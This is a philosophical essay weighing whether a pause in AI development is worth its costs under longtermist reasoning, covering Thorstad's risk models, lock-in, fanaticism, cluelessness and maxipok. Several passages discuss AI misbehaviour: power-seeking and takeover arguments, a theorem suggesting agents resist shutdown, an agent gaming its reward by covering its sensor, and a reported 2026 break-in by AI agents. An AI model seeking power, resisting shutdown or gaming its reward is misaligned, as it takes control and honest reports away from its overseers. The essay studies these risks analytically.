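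That figure is no more reliable than the guess of 0.1%, and it assumes that AI would remove the other risks almost immediately. AI could also increase some of them. Amodei lists bioterrorism as a danger of misuse, but expects AI to be one of the best defences against other AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously. If new models helped attackers before they helped defenders, a delay would reduce the danger from engineered pandemics while it lasted.

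Developers might keep some protective uses of AI during a pause. Guy Raveh, another of Barnett's readers, suggested slowing down language models while speeding up specialized tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Barnett replied that medicine needs factories, equipment and distribution as well as discoveries, and that general-purpose agents would help with all of these because they can replace workers in many kinds of job. He thinks the same abilities make the agents both useful and dangerous. Vaccines and other pandemic defences also have to be manufactured and distributed, so specialized AI might provide only part of the protection that a pause would postpone.

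## Whether the gain from delay lasts

A civilization that survives the arrival of AI can still perish in a war or a pandemic a century later. If such disasters are common enough, most of the future that advocates of delay hope to protect will never happen, even if delay makes AI much safer. The ten-million-year figure for the longest acceptable delay assumes that civilization lasts a billion years.

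### Thorstad's model

In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad works out what survival is worth if every century is as dangerous as this one. He accepts totalism and expected value for the sake of argument, so his result doesn't depend on rejecting longtermists' moral views. He also treats every existential catastrophe as extinction.

Let *r* be the existential risk in each century and *v* the value of each century that humanity gets through. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − *r*, the first two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

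*v* × [(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% a century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% a century, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks unchanged. The risk falls from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, so the chance of getting through the century rises by *fr*. Getting through it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything afterwards, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The gain is

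*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

Reducing this century's risk by a given proportion is worth the same however high the risk is. Halving it is worth half a century of value whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and removing it altogether is worth one century. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove but less future to save, because later centuries are just as dangerous.

Lowering the risk by one percentage point, from 20% to 19%, cuts it by one twentieth. That cut is worth five years of value, so the longest delay it can justify falls from ten million years to about five. Constant risk acts like a discount rate. A risk of 20% a century is about 0.22% a year, and at that rate the earlier formula for discounted value gives a maximum delay of 5.6 years when survival rises from 80% to 81%. As Thorstad points out, critics of longtermism can therefore discount the far future heavily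 without claiming that later lives matter less.

On this model, a two-year pause has to lower the risk by about 0.4 percentage points to make up for the later start. If ten billion people live in each century, surviving this one is worth 50 billion lives in expectation, so 124 million deaths during the pause raise the required reduction by another 0.25 points. The total required reduction of about 0.65 points is about 450,000 times the earlier threshold of 1 in 70 million.

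But a one-year pause could achieve this. It would need to remove about 0.32 points, and in Gan's model it removes at least 0.9 points whenever safety research is at least a tenth as productive as he assumes. Thorstad's result takes away the enormous margin in favour of delay, and whether any margin remains depends on how well the pause works.

Thorstad also tries more optimistic assumptions. If a century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, the same one-point cut is worth 25 years of value at today's level. If it grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 225 years, and if it grows with the cube, as it might for a civilization expanding through space in all directions, about 3,000. Growth does not lengthen the acceptable delay in the same way, because a delay that also postpones the growth loses more valuable years. If the whole future starts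 later, the limit is still 5.6 years.

Lowering the risk in every future century helps less than one might expect. If the risk starts at 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every century adds only as much value as five ninths of a century, while cutting it by nine tenths adds as much as 45 centuries.

### Estimates that leave out later risk

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad applies this reasoning to published estimates of the number of future lives. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 100 trillion lives on Earth falls to 40 billion if existential risk is 20% a century, and to a trillion if it is 1%.

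He thinks that even these figures may be too high, because they assume a constant population of ten billion. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and, even without a catastrophe, no more than 20 to 30 billion people are born after today. If 30 billion future lives are at stake, a two-year pause would have to lower extinction risk by about 0.4 percentage points to offset 124 million deaths. But the projection leaves out digital minds, and it assumes that recent family sizes will persist for many centuries, during which almost everything else about human life could change.

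Thorstad also objects that Bostrom's example of lowering existential risk by 1 in 100 million is a larger change than it sounds, because the figure refers to the total risk over a billion years. If the risk is the same in every century, humanity has a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long only if the risk per century is below about two in a million. Anyone who puts the present risk at 20% per century would have to believe that people could lower it about a hundred-thousandfold and keep it that low.

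Dan Keys questioned this calculation in a reply to *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)* (Eevee and Thorstad 2023), a blog version of the argument. He imagined someone who thinks humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 1 in 10,000 chance of lasting a billion years. Raising the first chance from 1% to 1.01% adds 1 in 100 million to the chance of lasting a billion years, without any change in later risks. Thorstad answered that the claim that risk will fall needs an argument, since the present danger comes from technology, which keeps advancing.

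### The time of perils

Many longtermists expect existential risk to fall. The time of perils hypothesis is that the risk is high now and will drop to a very low level if humanity gets through the present period. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the idea. He imagined that civilizations on many planets gain the power to destroy themselves and that only some learn to control it in time.

Thorstad agrees that this could make survival enormously valuable, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. The table uses his formula to show how many years of value would be gained by cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19%. Risk in later centuries stays at 20% per century until the dangerous period ends.

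| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 100 years | 81 | 44 | 18 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 800 | 410 | 140 | 19 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 8,000 | 4,100 | 1,350 | 150 |

Getting back to ten million years would require the danger to end this century and the later risk to be about one in ten million per century. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do a great deal to stay alive, but the second will almost certainly die whatever she does and might do better to enjoy the time she has.

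Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting the danger to end. One, from Sagan, is that humanity will grow wiser. He finds this too vague to support a large enough fall in risk. Greater unity, for instance, would make governments care about everyone instead of only their own citizens. But two countries each already contain more than 15% of the world's people, so a world government would have fewer than seven times as many people to protect as either country's government has now.

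Another reason is that richer societies buy more safety, as in the growth models that Aschenbrenner began publishing in 2020. Thorstad replies that the original model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards Earth. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best way, but each country gets only part of the benefit from making the world safer and would rather others paid for it.

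Settling space would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates that all natural risks contribute only 1 in 10,000 to a total existential risk of 1 in 6 this century. Thorstad thinks a superintelligence able to control all life on Earth could probably also defeat a few colonists on Mars. Settlements around distant stars would have years of warning, but he expects that humanity won't be able to build them for many millennia. If the risk were 20% a century, humanity would have about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving for 50 centuries to build them.

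*Space settlement and the time of perils*, an essay by Matthew Rendall, defends space settlement because a species is more likely to survive if it is widely distributed. The case is stronger if AI speeds up settlement, since the wait could then be short. But distance is weak protection against a hostile AI, which could travel wherever settlers can.

#### Whether aligned AI would end the danger

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period. That possibility matters most to the argument for delay, because anyone who fears a permanent AI takeover already believes AI could become powerful enough to control the world. If people managed to align a system that powerful, it could presumably stop terrorists from releasing a virus.

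*Duration of the time of perils*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry, lists several ways the time of perils could end, from a comment by Carl Shulman. Aligned AI could block threats from misaligned AI, and AI police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Cheap local production would let a damaged economy regrow from a small area. Shulman also expects the world to keep changing until it reaches some stable condition, and then to stay there.

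Some of the danger may also end because the transition to superintelligence happens only once. Rendall argues in *Extinction risk and longtermism* that this risk does not recur every century, since superintelligence will either prove impossible, arrive and be survived, or end humanity. This alone would not make the future long. Ord's estimates imply a risk of about 8.6% from other human-made causes this century. If that risk stayed the same in every later century, cutting AI risk by one percentage point would add about 12 years to humanity's expected future. The larger gains require AI to suppress the other dangers as well.

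A reader of Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, observed that this changes the longtermist argument. The argument began with a vast future and a dangerous technology, and it now also assumes that this technology will make everything else safe. Delay then prolongs the dangerous period, which is why other risks of 0.1% a year raised the threshold for a two-year pause to about 1 in 500.

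### How likely the safe future has to be

In an earlier version of his paper, Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false". Chappell (2025) replies in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that a hypothesis can be probably false and still account for most of an expected value, because even a 1% chance of an extremely long future gives survival great value, unless some equally large harm cancels it.

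The calculation supports his argument. If humanity has a 1% chance of being safe for a billion years after surviving AI, and otherwise has a negligible future, the threshold for a two-year pause rises from 1 in 70 million to 1 in 700,000. Thorstad's constant-risk model would determine the result only for someone who thought the chance of the safe future was at most a few in a million.

Thorstad has since suggested that the right probability could be that low. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), he breaks the hypothesis into four claims:

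- existential risk this century is very high, perhaps 10–20%;
- it will fall quickly within a few centuries;
- it will fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000;
- it will then stay low for a million or a billion years without exception.

He thinks it is not obvious that all four together deserve a probability near 1%, or even one in 100,000. People can invent countless detailed stories about the far future, and since most of them are incompatible, most must have tiny probabilities. His example is a "time of carols", in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. He also warns longtermists against answering every objection by saying their view has at least a 1% chance of being right. Each such answer divides the expected value by a hundred, so a dozen of them would cancel out even an astronomical value.

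Chappell is right about the arithmetic, and Thorstad is right that somebody has to justify the 1%. But the comparison with carols is unfair. In the discussion of Thorstad's post, David Mathers pointed out that people generally want humanity to survive and will probably keep wanting it, so they have a reason to bring about a safe future and keep it safe. Nobody has a comparable reason to arrange endless carols. This supports a probability well above those of arbitrary stories, but it doesn't show whether people would succeed.

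One commenter on Chappell's essay thought a much slower decline in risk might be enough. If the risk in the *N*th century is about 1/*N*, the expected length of the future is infinite, and nobody has to be confident that any particular century will be extremely safe. This is mathematically correct, but the expected length grows very slowly as more centuries are counted. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and then falls to 1/6, 1/7, 1/8 and so on. Humanity's expected survival time over the next billion years is then only about 58 centuries, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds about 73 years to it. If the population stays steady, the risk must therefore fall faster than this for the gain to be astronomical.

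### Gains that later events cancel

Events other than extinction could also cancel the benefit of surviving AI. The philosopher Christian Tarsney models "exogenous nullifying events", after which the world is in the same condition whatever people did earlier. Some are bad, such as a later extinction that ends a civilization an earlier effort had saved. An event can also be good and have this effect. If humanity died out and another species later evolved and built an equally good civilization, preventing the extinction would have made little difference from then on.

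Thorstad describes a simplified version of the model. A million dollars can either provide 10,000 years of healthy life now or slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. If it survives, it expands in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star it settles adds a twentieth of the value of life on Earth today. Nullifying events occur at a constant yearly rate *r*, so the chance that the gain still exists *t* years later is e^(−*rt*). The expected value of the effort to prevent extinction is

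*p* × ∫ (*v*ₑ + *v*ₛ × *n*(*t*)) × e^(−*rt*) d*t*

where *p* is the increase in the chance of survival, *v*ₑ is the value of life on Earth, *v*ₛ is the value added by each star, and *n*(*t*) is the number of stars reached by time *t*.

Preventing extinction is the better use of the money if *r* is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% a century. At that rate, the gain lasts 7,400 years on average. The result is very sensitive to *r*, because the settled region grows with the cube of time. Halving *r* makes the contribution from the stars roughly 16 times larger.

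It is also sensitive to the speed of settlement. Thorstad supposes that colonists take a thousand years to fill a planet before moving on to the next star, five light years away. The rate then must be below 0.0000145 a year, or about 0.15% a century. At Tarsney's original threshold, the near-term spending becomes about 500 times better.

These thresholds don't apply to a pause, which costs vastly more than a million dollars and might reduce risk by vastly more. But the average time before a nullifying event can replace the length of the future in the break-even formula. If such events happen at a rate of 1% a century, the gain lasts about 10,000 years. With ten billion lives a century, a two-year pause would have to lower the risk by about 1 in 3,000 to break even.

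Barnett suggests that humans will eventually lose control to AI anyway, which would be one such event. If this happened after 2,000 years on average, and the AI systems that took over then were no better than those that would take over now, a two-year pause would have to lower takeover risk by about 0.16 percentage points to be worthwhile. This threshold is high by longtermist standards, but much smaller than the reduction that advocates of a pause expect.

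The condition about the later systems is doubtful. People who had learned how to shape an AI's goals could choose successors that were far better than a system that had seized power, and the benefit would continue after humans gave up control. Barnett's conclusion therefore also requires that nobody can improve the terms on which humans hand over control. This might be true if competition always left the fastest-expanding systems in control of the future. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that evolutionary pressure is that strong, because future people will probably understand it and be able to coordinate against it.

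### Two mechanisms of lock-in

The main reply to the view that the effects of any action eventually fade is that the future may soon become much harder to change. MacAskill and Assadi think such a lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction, and they describe two ways it could happen. Both depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that humans can.

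#### Institutions that AI enforces

Human institutions change partly because the people who run them die and their successors want different things. An AI system could make exact copies of itself and keep backups in many places. It could also check its current goals against the original version and restore that version if they had changed. If people had such a system enforce a constitution, it might do so indefinitely. The system could also set up its own government, with goals that never changed.

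A short-lived advantage could become permanent. In one of MacAskill and Assadi's examples, a dictator secures power for ten years and uses that time to find a way to stay for another twenty. AGI arrives during those twenty years, and the dictator uses it to make the regime permanent.

Thorstad questions whether an organization founded today to reduce risk would have descendants in millions of years. An AI enforcer might last longer than any human one, but to have an even chance of surviving for a billion years, its chance of failing in each century could be no more than about 1 in 14 million. Backups would protect it against accidental damage but not against a flaw in the original design, because every copy would have the same flaw.

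The enforcer also has to interpret old rules in new cases, because no constitution can anticipate everything that will happen in a billion years. The institutions may drift if the enforcer has much discretion, but otherwise they may break down when circumstances change. The mechanism also requires an AI that reliably does what its designers intended, so people who cannot yet align AI might lock in something that nobody chose.

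#### Star systems that are easy to defend

The other mechanism is the division of space. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that a group in control of a star system might be able to hold it even against an attacker with far more resources. Attackers would have to hit targets light years away, while defenders could surround themselves with clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker hoped to capture. If defence is that much easier, whoever settles a region first could keep it for as long as anyone lives there.

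Nobody knows what weapons a civilization with the most advanced possible technology would have. Thorstad notes that some writers, including Daniel Deudney, expect space settlement to raise existential risk by leading to military conflict. Dust also would not block messages, so a settlement that exchanged information with its neighbours could still fall to hostile software or persuasion.

Secure borders would determine which group owned a star system, but not what the group's descendants valued. The inhabitants of two neighbouring systems could change their laws and beliefs many times without any invasion, and the original difference between them might disappear. Each system would probably also need AI-enforced institutions for the values of its first settlers to last.

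If either mechanism works, it would preserve bad outcomes as readily as good ones, including any that a delay had made more likely. Neither can operate before AGI exists, so a pause would not make its own benefits permanent. They would last only if the extra time changed which AI systems people built, what goals those systems had, or who controlled them when lock-in occurred.

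## Acting on small probabilities and poorly known effects

Every threshold so far assumes that expected value is the right guide to choice and that somebody can estimate the expected value of a delay. Critics of the first assumption object to fanaticism, the readiness to give up any sure good for a tiny chance of a vast enough one. Critics of the second raise the problem of cluelessness, which is not knowing even whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad. People often merge these objections, but each problem can occur without the other. A lottery ticket has a tiny chance of winning, though winning would clearly be good. A war may be certain to change the next thousand years without anyone knowing whether the change will be for better or worse.

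### Pascal's mugging and the devil's tickets

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance of repayment at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. That is an expected gain of 100 days in exchange for one, so Pascal hands over the wallet. If Pascal had been more sceptical, the mugger could have promised more.

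The difficulty remains even if someone who would refuse concludes that expected value theory is wrong. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a person who is due to die that night but has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them to 99.9% of what it was. Each swap seems worth taking, but after 50,000 of them the ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

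Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of risky choice must be reckless, timid or non-transitive:

- On a reckless theory, a tiny enough chance of a large enough prize is better than any sure thing.
- On a timid theory, there are cases in which no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a very small fall in the chance of winning it.
- On a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

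The proof uses the devil's method. If a theory isn't timid, a bigger prize can always make up for a small enough cut in probability. A finite number of such cuts leads from certainty to any probability above zero. If betterness is transitive, the long shot at the end is better than the sure thing at the start, so the theory is reckless.

Timidity has strange results, though it may look sensible. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A second raffle has the same chance of winning, but a winning ticket has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1% chance of saving 999. The second raffle seems clearly better. Each further change multiplies the larger prize by ten and takes one life off the smaller one, which again seems a great improvement. After 1,000 changes in all, the raffle offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory can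 imply that this final raffle is no better than the first.

The most natural reason for timidity is a ceiling on value, but a ceiling makes choices depend on what happens in places that nobody can affect. If enough good things had already happened in remote galaxies to bring the total near the ceiling, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would be worth almost nothing.

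Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, concludes that fanaticism is the least bad option. Suppose we reject it and hold that a one-in-a-trillion chance of a prize, however large, is never better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. If such a chance is sometimes better than saving one life for certain, then multiplying every payoff by 1,000 can reverse the ranking, although totalists hold that the thousandth life is worth as much as the first. If it is never better than any sure gain, however small, then there must be two almost identical probabilities such that a trivial gain at the higher one is at least as good as an astronomical gain at the lower one.

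Wilkinson also distrusts the intuition against fanaticism, because people judge small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when the chance of a false fingerprint match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million.

His conclusion is still hard to accept. In his main example, $2,000 could save one person from malaria for certain, or it could pay for research with perhaps a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Fanaticism favours the research. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, treats decision theory as a tool that stops working when values are huge, and that people can sometimes decline to use without being irrational. This avoids the paradox, but someone deciding about AI would still need to know whether 10¹⁶ future lives is too large a value for the tool to handle.

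### Ignoring very small probabilities

A simple way to resist the mugger is to ignore any outcome whose probability falls below a threshold. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview with the philosopher Petra Kosonen, lists some proposed thresholds. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day. The mathematician Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion.

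A threshold below which probabilities are ignored is arbitrary, and it makes the answer depend on how finely someone divides up the possibilities. The chance of extinction between one and two o'clock one afternoon in 2055 is tiny, and so is the chance for every other hour. Someone who applied the rule hour by hour would therefore ignore a large total risk. Under the rule, a free ticket with a tiny chance of a prize is also no better than no ticket.

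A more careful version ignores only the very best and very worst outcomes, and only if they are improbable enough. This avoids both problems, but a trader could get people who follow it to pay for something they could have kept for free.

### Whether the case for delay depends on long shots

In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) argues that longtermism holds even if people ignore small probabilities. Whether this is true for AI depends on which probability is small.

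The total risk is not small on most estimates. Even the survey medians of 5% to 10% are at least 500 times Buffon's threshold. A government that could cut the risk from 10% to 9% would have a 1 in 100 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and acting on a chance of that size is not fanatical.

A two-year pause that lowered extinction risk by 1 in 10 million would exceed the totalist's break-even point of 1 in 70 million, even though it would be 99.99999% likely to prevent nothing and might lead to 124 million deaths. Someone who used Buffon's threshold would reject this pause and require a cut of at least 0.01 percentage points. That standard is far stricter than the totalist's, but advocates of delay can accept it because they expect a pause to reduce the risk by much more.

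One person's chance of making a difference is much smaller. Suppose a campaigner has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a government to adopt the pause that cuts the risk from 10% to 9%. Her chance of preventing a catastrophe is then 1 in 10 million, which Buffon and Condorcet would both ignore. On the Earth-only estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, she saves a billion lives in expectation. If only people alive now count, she saves 800 in expectation, and the expected loss to them from the pause could be as high as 1,240 lives.

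Kosonen considers this the strongest way to turn discounting against longtermism. In reply, she imagines an asteroid that many defence systems could try to deflect, each with a tiny chance of hitting it. If all their operators ignored tiny chances, the asteroid would almost certainly strike, even though together they could probably have stopped it. Similarly, if 300,000 campaigners each had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of bringing about the pause, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would succeed. A sensible rule for discounting would therefore have to consider what the whole group can achieve. This argument defends people who join a large effort with a fair chance of success, but it does not defend a lone donor to a scheme with almost no chance.

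The vast future may itself be improbable. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Tarsney's work on nullifying events gives an example in which $1 million spent on preventing extinction does over a hundred billion times as much good as the same sum spent on public health. The example relies partly on a one-in-a-million chance of a future in which the average star supports at least 10²⁵ lives at a time.

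Suppose that a civilization that survives AI has a one-in-a-million chance of containing 10²⁴ future lives, and will otherwise last another 1,000 years, with ten billion lives a century. A two-year pause that lowers the risk by one percentage point saves 10¹⁶ lives in expectation, nearly all of them in the one-in-a-million case. Without that case, the pause saves a billion lives, still about three times as many as it loses (at most 124 million present lives, plus 200 million from the later start). But if the pause lowers the risk by only 0.1 points, it saves 100 million lives without the one-in-a-million case, and can be justified only by including that case.

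Rendall thinks the good case is much more likely than this. *Extinction risk and longtermism* says that people could reasonably give a 5% or 10% chance to something securing humanity's long-term survival. At 5%, a one-percentage-point cut in AI risk has a 1 in 2,000 chance of securing a very long future, which is above Buffon's threshold. If the chance of a safe future is only 1 in 100,000, which Thorstad thinks may already be too generous, that chance falls to 1 in 10 million. Whether the astronomical part of the case for delay rests on a very small probability therefore also depends on who is right about the time of perils.

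### Not knowing which way the effects go

In the 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, Greaves distinguishes simple cluelessness, which is harmless, from complex cluelessness, which is troubling. Helping a stranger across the road may slightly change when she gets home, and so which people are later born and everything they do. But there is no more reason to expect a tyrant among them if she gets help than if she doesn't, so the unknown effects cancel out in expectation. This is simple cluelessness. Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, saving children from malaria may change the size of later populations, which could be good or bad for the people in them.

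A pause is a complex case because it would give safety researchers time but might also help an authoritarian state catch up. Suppose the evidence is consistent with any estimate from a two-percentage-point fall in total existential risk to a one-point rise, and favours none of them. The midpoint, a fall of half a point, would easily justify a pause for a totalist. But choosing the midpoint would be arbitrary, and the size of the future can't settle the question.

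Barnett believes that people can reliably predict only short-term consequences, and that these should therefore decide policy on AI. He points out that housing experts have plenty of data and still disagree about what a policy will do over the next 20 or 30 years. Almost nobody would accept a disastrous war because someone had calculated that it would bring benefits over the next billion years, and he sees no reason to treat AI differently.

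Good evidence supports part of this. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* reports that experts' political and economic forecasts are often poor, and less accurate the further ahead they look. In complex systems, tiny differences can grow into very large ones. Tarsney also finds few examples of people correctly predicting the effects of their actions even centuries ahead, though he knows of no set of forecasts looking more than a century ahead that could be used to measure accuracy.

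But some long-run effects can be predicted without detailed forecasts. Tarsney considers attempts to put the world into a state that tends to last, when it would otherwise have stayed in a worse one. Someone who prevents human extinction needs to know that there would otherwise have been no people, and that nothing similar was likely to replace them, but she doesn't need to know what people will be doing in the year 9000. In a reply to Barnett, Charlie Guthmann imagines going back five million years and hearing that humans would one day exist. He could not have predicted much about the chimpanzees' future, but he might have guessed that humans would dominate them and that their numbers would fall.

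This answers much of Barnett's objection. Whether a two-year pause would prevent an AI catastrophe depends mainly on the next decade or two, roughly the period a housing forecast covers. The forecast is still difficult, and people could be wrong about whether a pause would raise or lower the risk. The permanence of extinction also doesn't show that a human-led future would be better than an AI-led one. Guthmann himself says there is no agreement on whether human expansion into space would be good on balance.

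Barnett's own case also depends on a difficult forecast. He expects AI to save nearly a billion people over a decade, partly by slowing or reversing ageing, and no past technology has done anything like that. If the lack of a track record counts against predictions of an AI takeover, it also counts against his.

He also rejects a general rule of caution before momentous changes, because he knows of no historical case that clearly vindicates it. He doubts, for example, that Britain would have done better to industrialize slowly. But history could not provide such a case for extinction, because every civilization that can look back has survived, however dangerous its past choices were.

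### Doubts about the evidence for AI risk

A forecast for the next decade still needs evidence, and Thorstad doubts that the evidence for AI risk is strong. In *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, he told Pierson and Gibert that he doesn't think existential risk is very high. He admires effective altruists' work on global health because it rests on firm evidence, and he sees their turn to longtermism as a move to causes with less evidence.

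Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines one of the main arguments for expecting an AI takeover. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version makes six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
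4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over humans.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad focuses on the idea, used to support claims 3 and 4, that power is useful for almost any goal. He doesn't deny that power is useful, but he says the argument has to show that AI systems would want it so much that they would accept the ruin of humanity to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

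Researchers have trained systems that pursued the wrong goal. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Thorstad thinks we can learn little from such mistakes about systems with a broad understanding of human morality. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

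He also disputes a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which people often cite as proof that AI systems will resist being switched off. Roughly, the theorem covers every way of reassigning an agent's rewards among the possible outcomes. In most cases, the agent does better by keeping its options open, and shutdown closes nearly all its options. Thorstad objects that a real agent acts on the values it has, not on a shuffled version of them. Most ways of shuffling a kind person's values would make her cruel, but that doesn't mean she is kind by luck.

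The test of GPT-4o is the weakest part of Thorstad's case. The OpenAI agents' attack in 2026 showed that good answers in conversation are a poor guide to what agents do. The attack gives some support to Carlsmith's fourth claim but much less to his fifth, since breaking into one company is very far from disempowering humanity. Thorstad also leaves out the danger that people will use AI to build biological weapons or seize power themselves.

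An argument can be weak without its conclusion being very unlikely. Suppose each of Carlsmith's claims has an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are, which makes the risk about 26%. If Thorstad's objections reduce the fourth claim's chance to 10%, the risk is still about 3%. To get it below Buffon's 1 in 10,000, Thorstad would need to be more than 99.9% sure that the fourth claim is false. He could fairly reply that nobody has evidence for the 80% or the 10%. He also thinks that so much political concern requires a correspondingly strong argument, but 99.9% confidence would need strong evidence too.

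Thorstad's doubts make the most difference to a government that counts only people alive now. If the total risk from AI were 1%, even a two-year pause that removed all of it would fall short of the reduction of about 1.6 percentage points that such a government would require. A totalist would accept the pause if it removed a thousandth of that 1%, but the chance of preventing a catastrophe would then be 1 in 100,000, which is small enough that Buffon would ignore it.

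## Whether to aim only at avoiding catastrophe

In nearly every calculation so far, the value of a delay depends on how much it changes the probability of an existential catastrophe. A delay could also change how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. Whether longtermists can ignore this effect depends on how far they should trust maxipok, the rule of thumb that Bostrom derived in 2013 from the size of the possible loss.

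### What maxipok asks for

Bostrom proposes that people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole should maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Even for them, he calls this "at best" a rule of thumb, since preventing these catastrophes is not the only moral end. He means it to help set priorities, because unrestricted altruism is scarce and he doesn't want people to waste it on projects that feel good and achieve little.

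Maxipok is easy to confuse with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Nobody can reduce existential risk to zero, because a change in the state of empty space might have begun in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and could destroy Earth tomorrow. Every action's worst case therefore includes extinction, so, as Bostrom observes, someone following maximin would choose whatever was most enjoyable in the meantime. Someone following maxipok considers the probability of catastrophe, and so has a reason to reduce it.

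Maxipok favours the AI policy that leaves total existential risk lowest, counting permanent dictatorship and stagnation as well as AI takeover. Deaths during a pause make no difference. Taken literally, the rule favours a two-year pause that lowers the risk by 1 in a billion, whereas a totalist using the Earth-only estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives would require a reduction of about 1 in 70 million to outweigh those deaths. The difference hardly matters in practice, because any pause worth debating would probably change the risk by far more than either figure.

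If the only aim is to avoid catastrophe, someone can compare a pause with more safety research by asking how much each lowers the risk, without first working out what an ideal society would be like. Countries with opposed ideals can also share this aim, since none of them wants everyone to die.

A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a short version of MacAskill and Assadi's argument, said the rule's main problem is that it sets a target without showing how to reach it. Slowing AI might lower the risk of catastrophe, but so might pressing on, if less scrupulous developers would otherwise be the first to build a badly aligned system. This is a fair objection to treating maxipok as an argument for delay, but it gives no reason to prefer a broader target. If people can't tell whether a pause makes extinction more likely, they will find it even harder to tell whether it makes civilization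 better in a million years.

### Beckstead's objection

Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, agrees that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the far future, but denies that this is a reason to focus only on existential risk. He distinguishes speeding up development from changing its direction, which he calls a trajectory change. Thomas Edison's invention of the light bulb mostly sped up progress, because somebody else would have invented it later. By contrast, the particular group of men who wrote the US Constitution could easily have written a different document, and the one they wrote is now hard to alter.

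Preventing an existential catastrophe is an extreme trajectory change, but there are many smaller ones. Beckstead thinks some of today's values, social norms and political systems could influence civilization for as long as it lasts. Future people might not correct a bad norm, because people who grew up with it might see nothing wrong.

Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up progress. According to Beckstead, Bostrom did not show that it matters more than other trajectory changes. Extinction is a bigger loss than a future one millionth worse than it could have been, but where effort does the most good also depends on how much effort is already going into each problem and how much difference more would make. If 10¹⁶ lives are still to come, making the whole future one millionth better is worth as much as saving ten billion lives.

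Beckstead therefore proposes the weaker conclusion that the best action depends mainly on how our choices change the world's trajectory. He thinks this gives some support to broad measures such as improving education, science and political systems, because people can rarely foresee which small changes will last. For example, nobody could have predicted the lasting effects of Jesus's life. He leaves open whether broad measures are better than work on specific risks.

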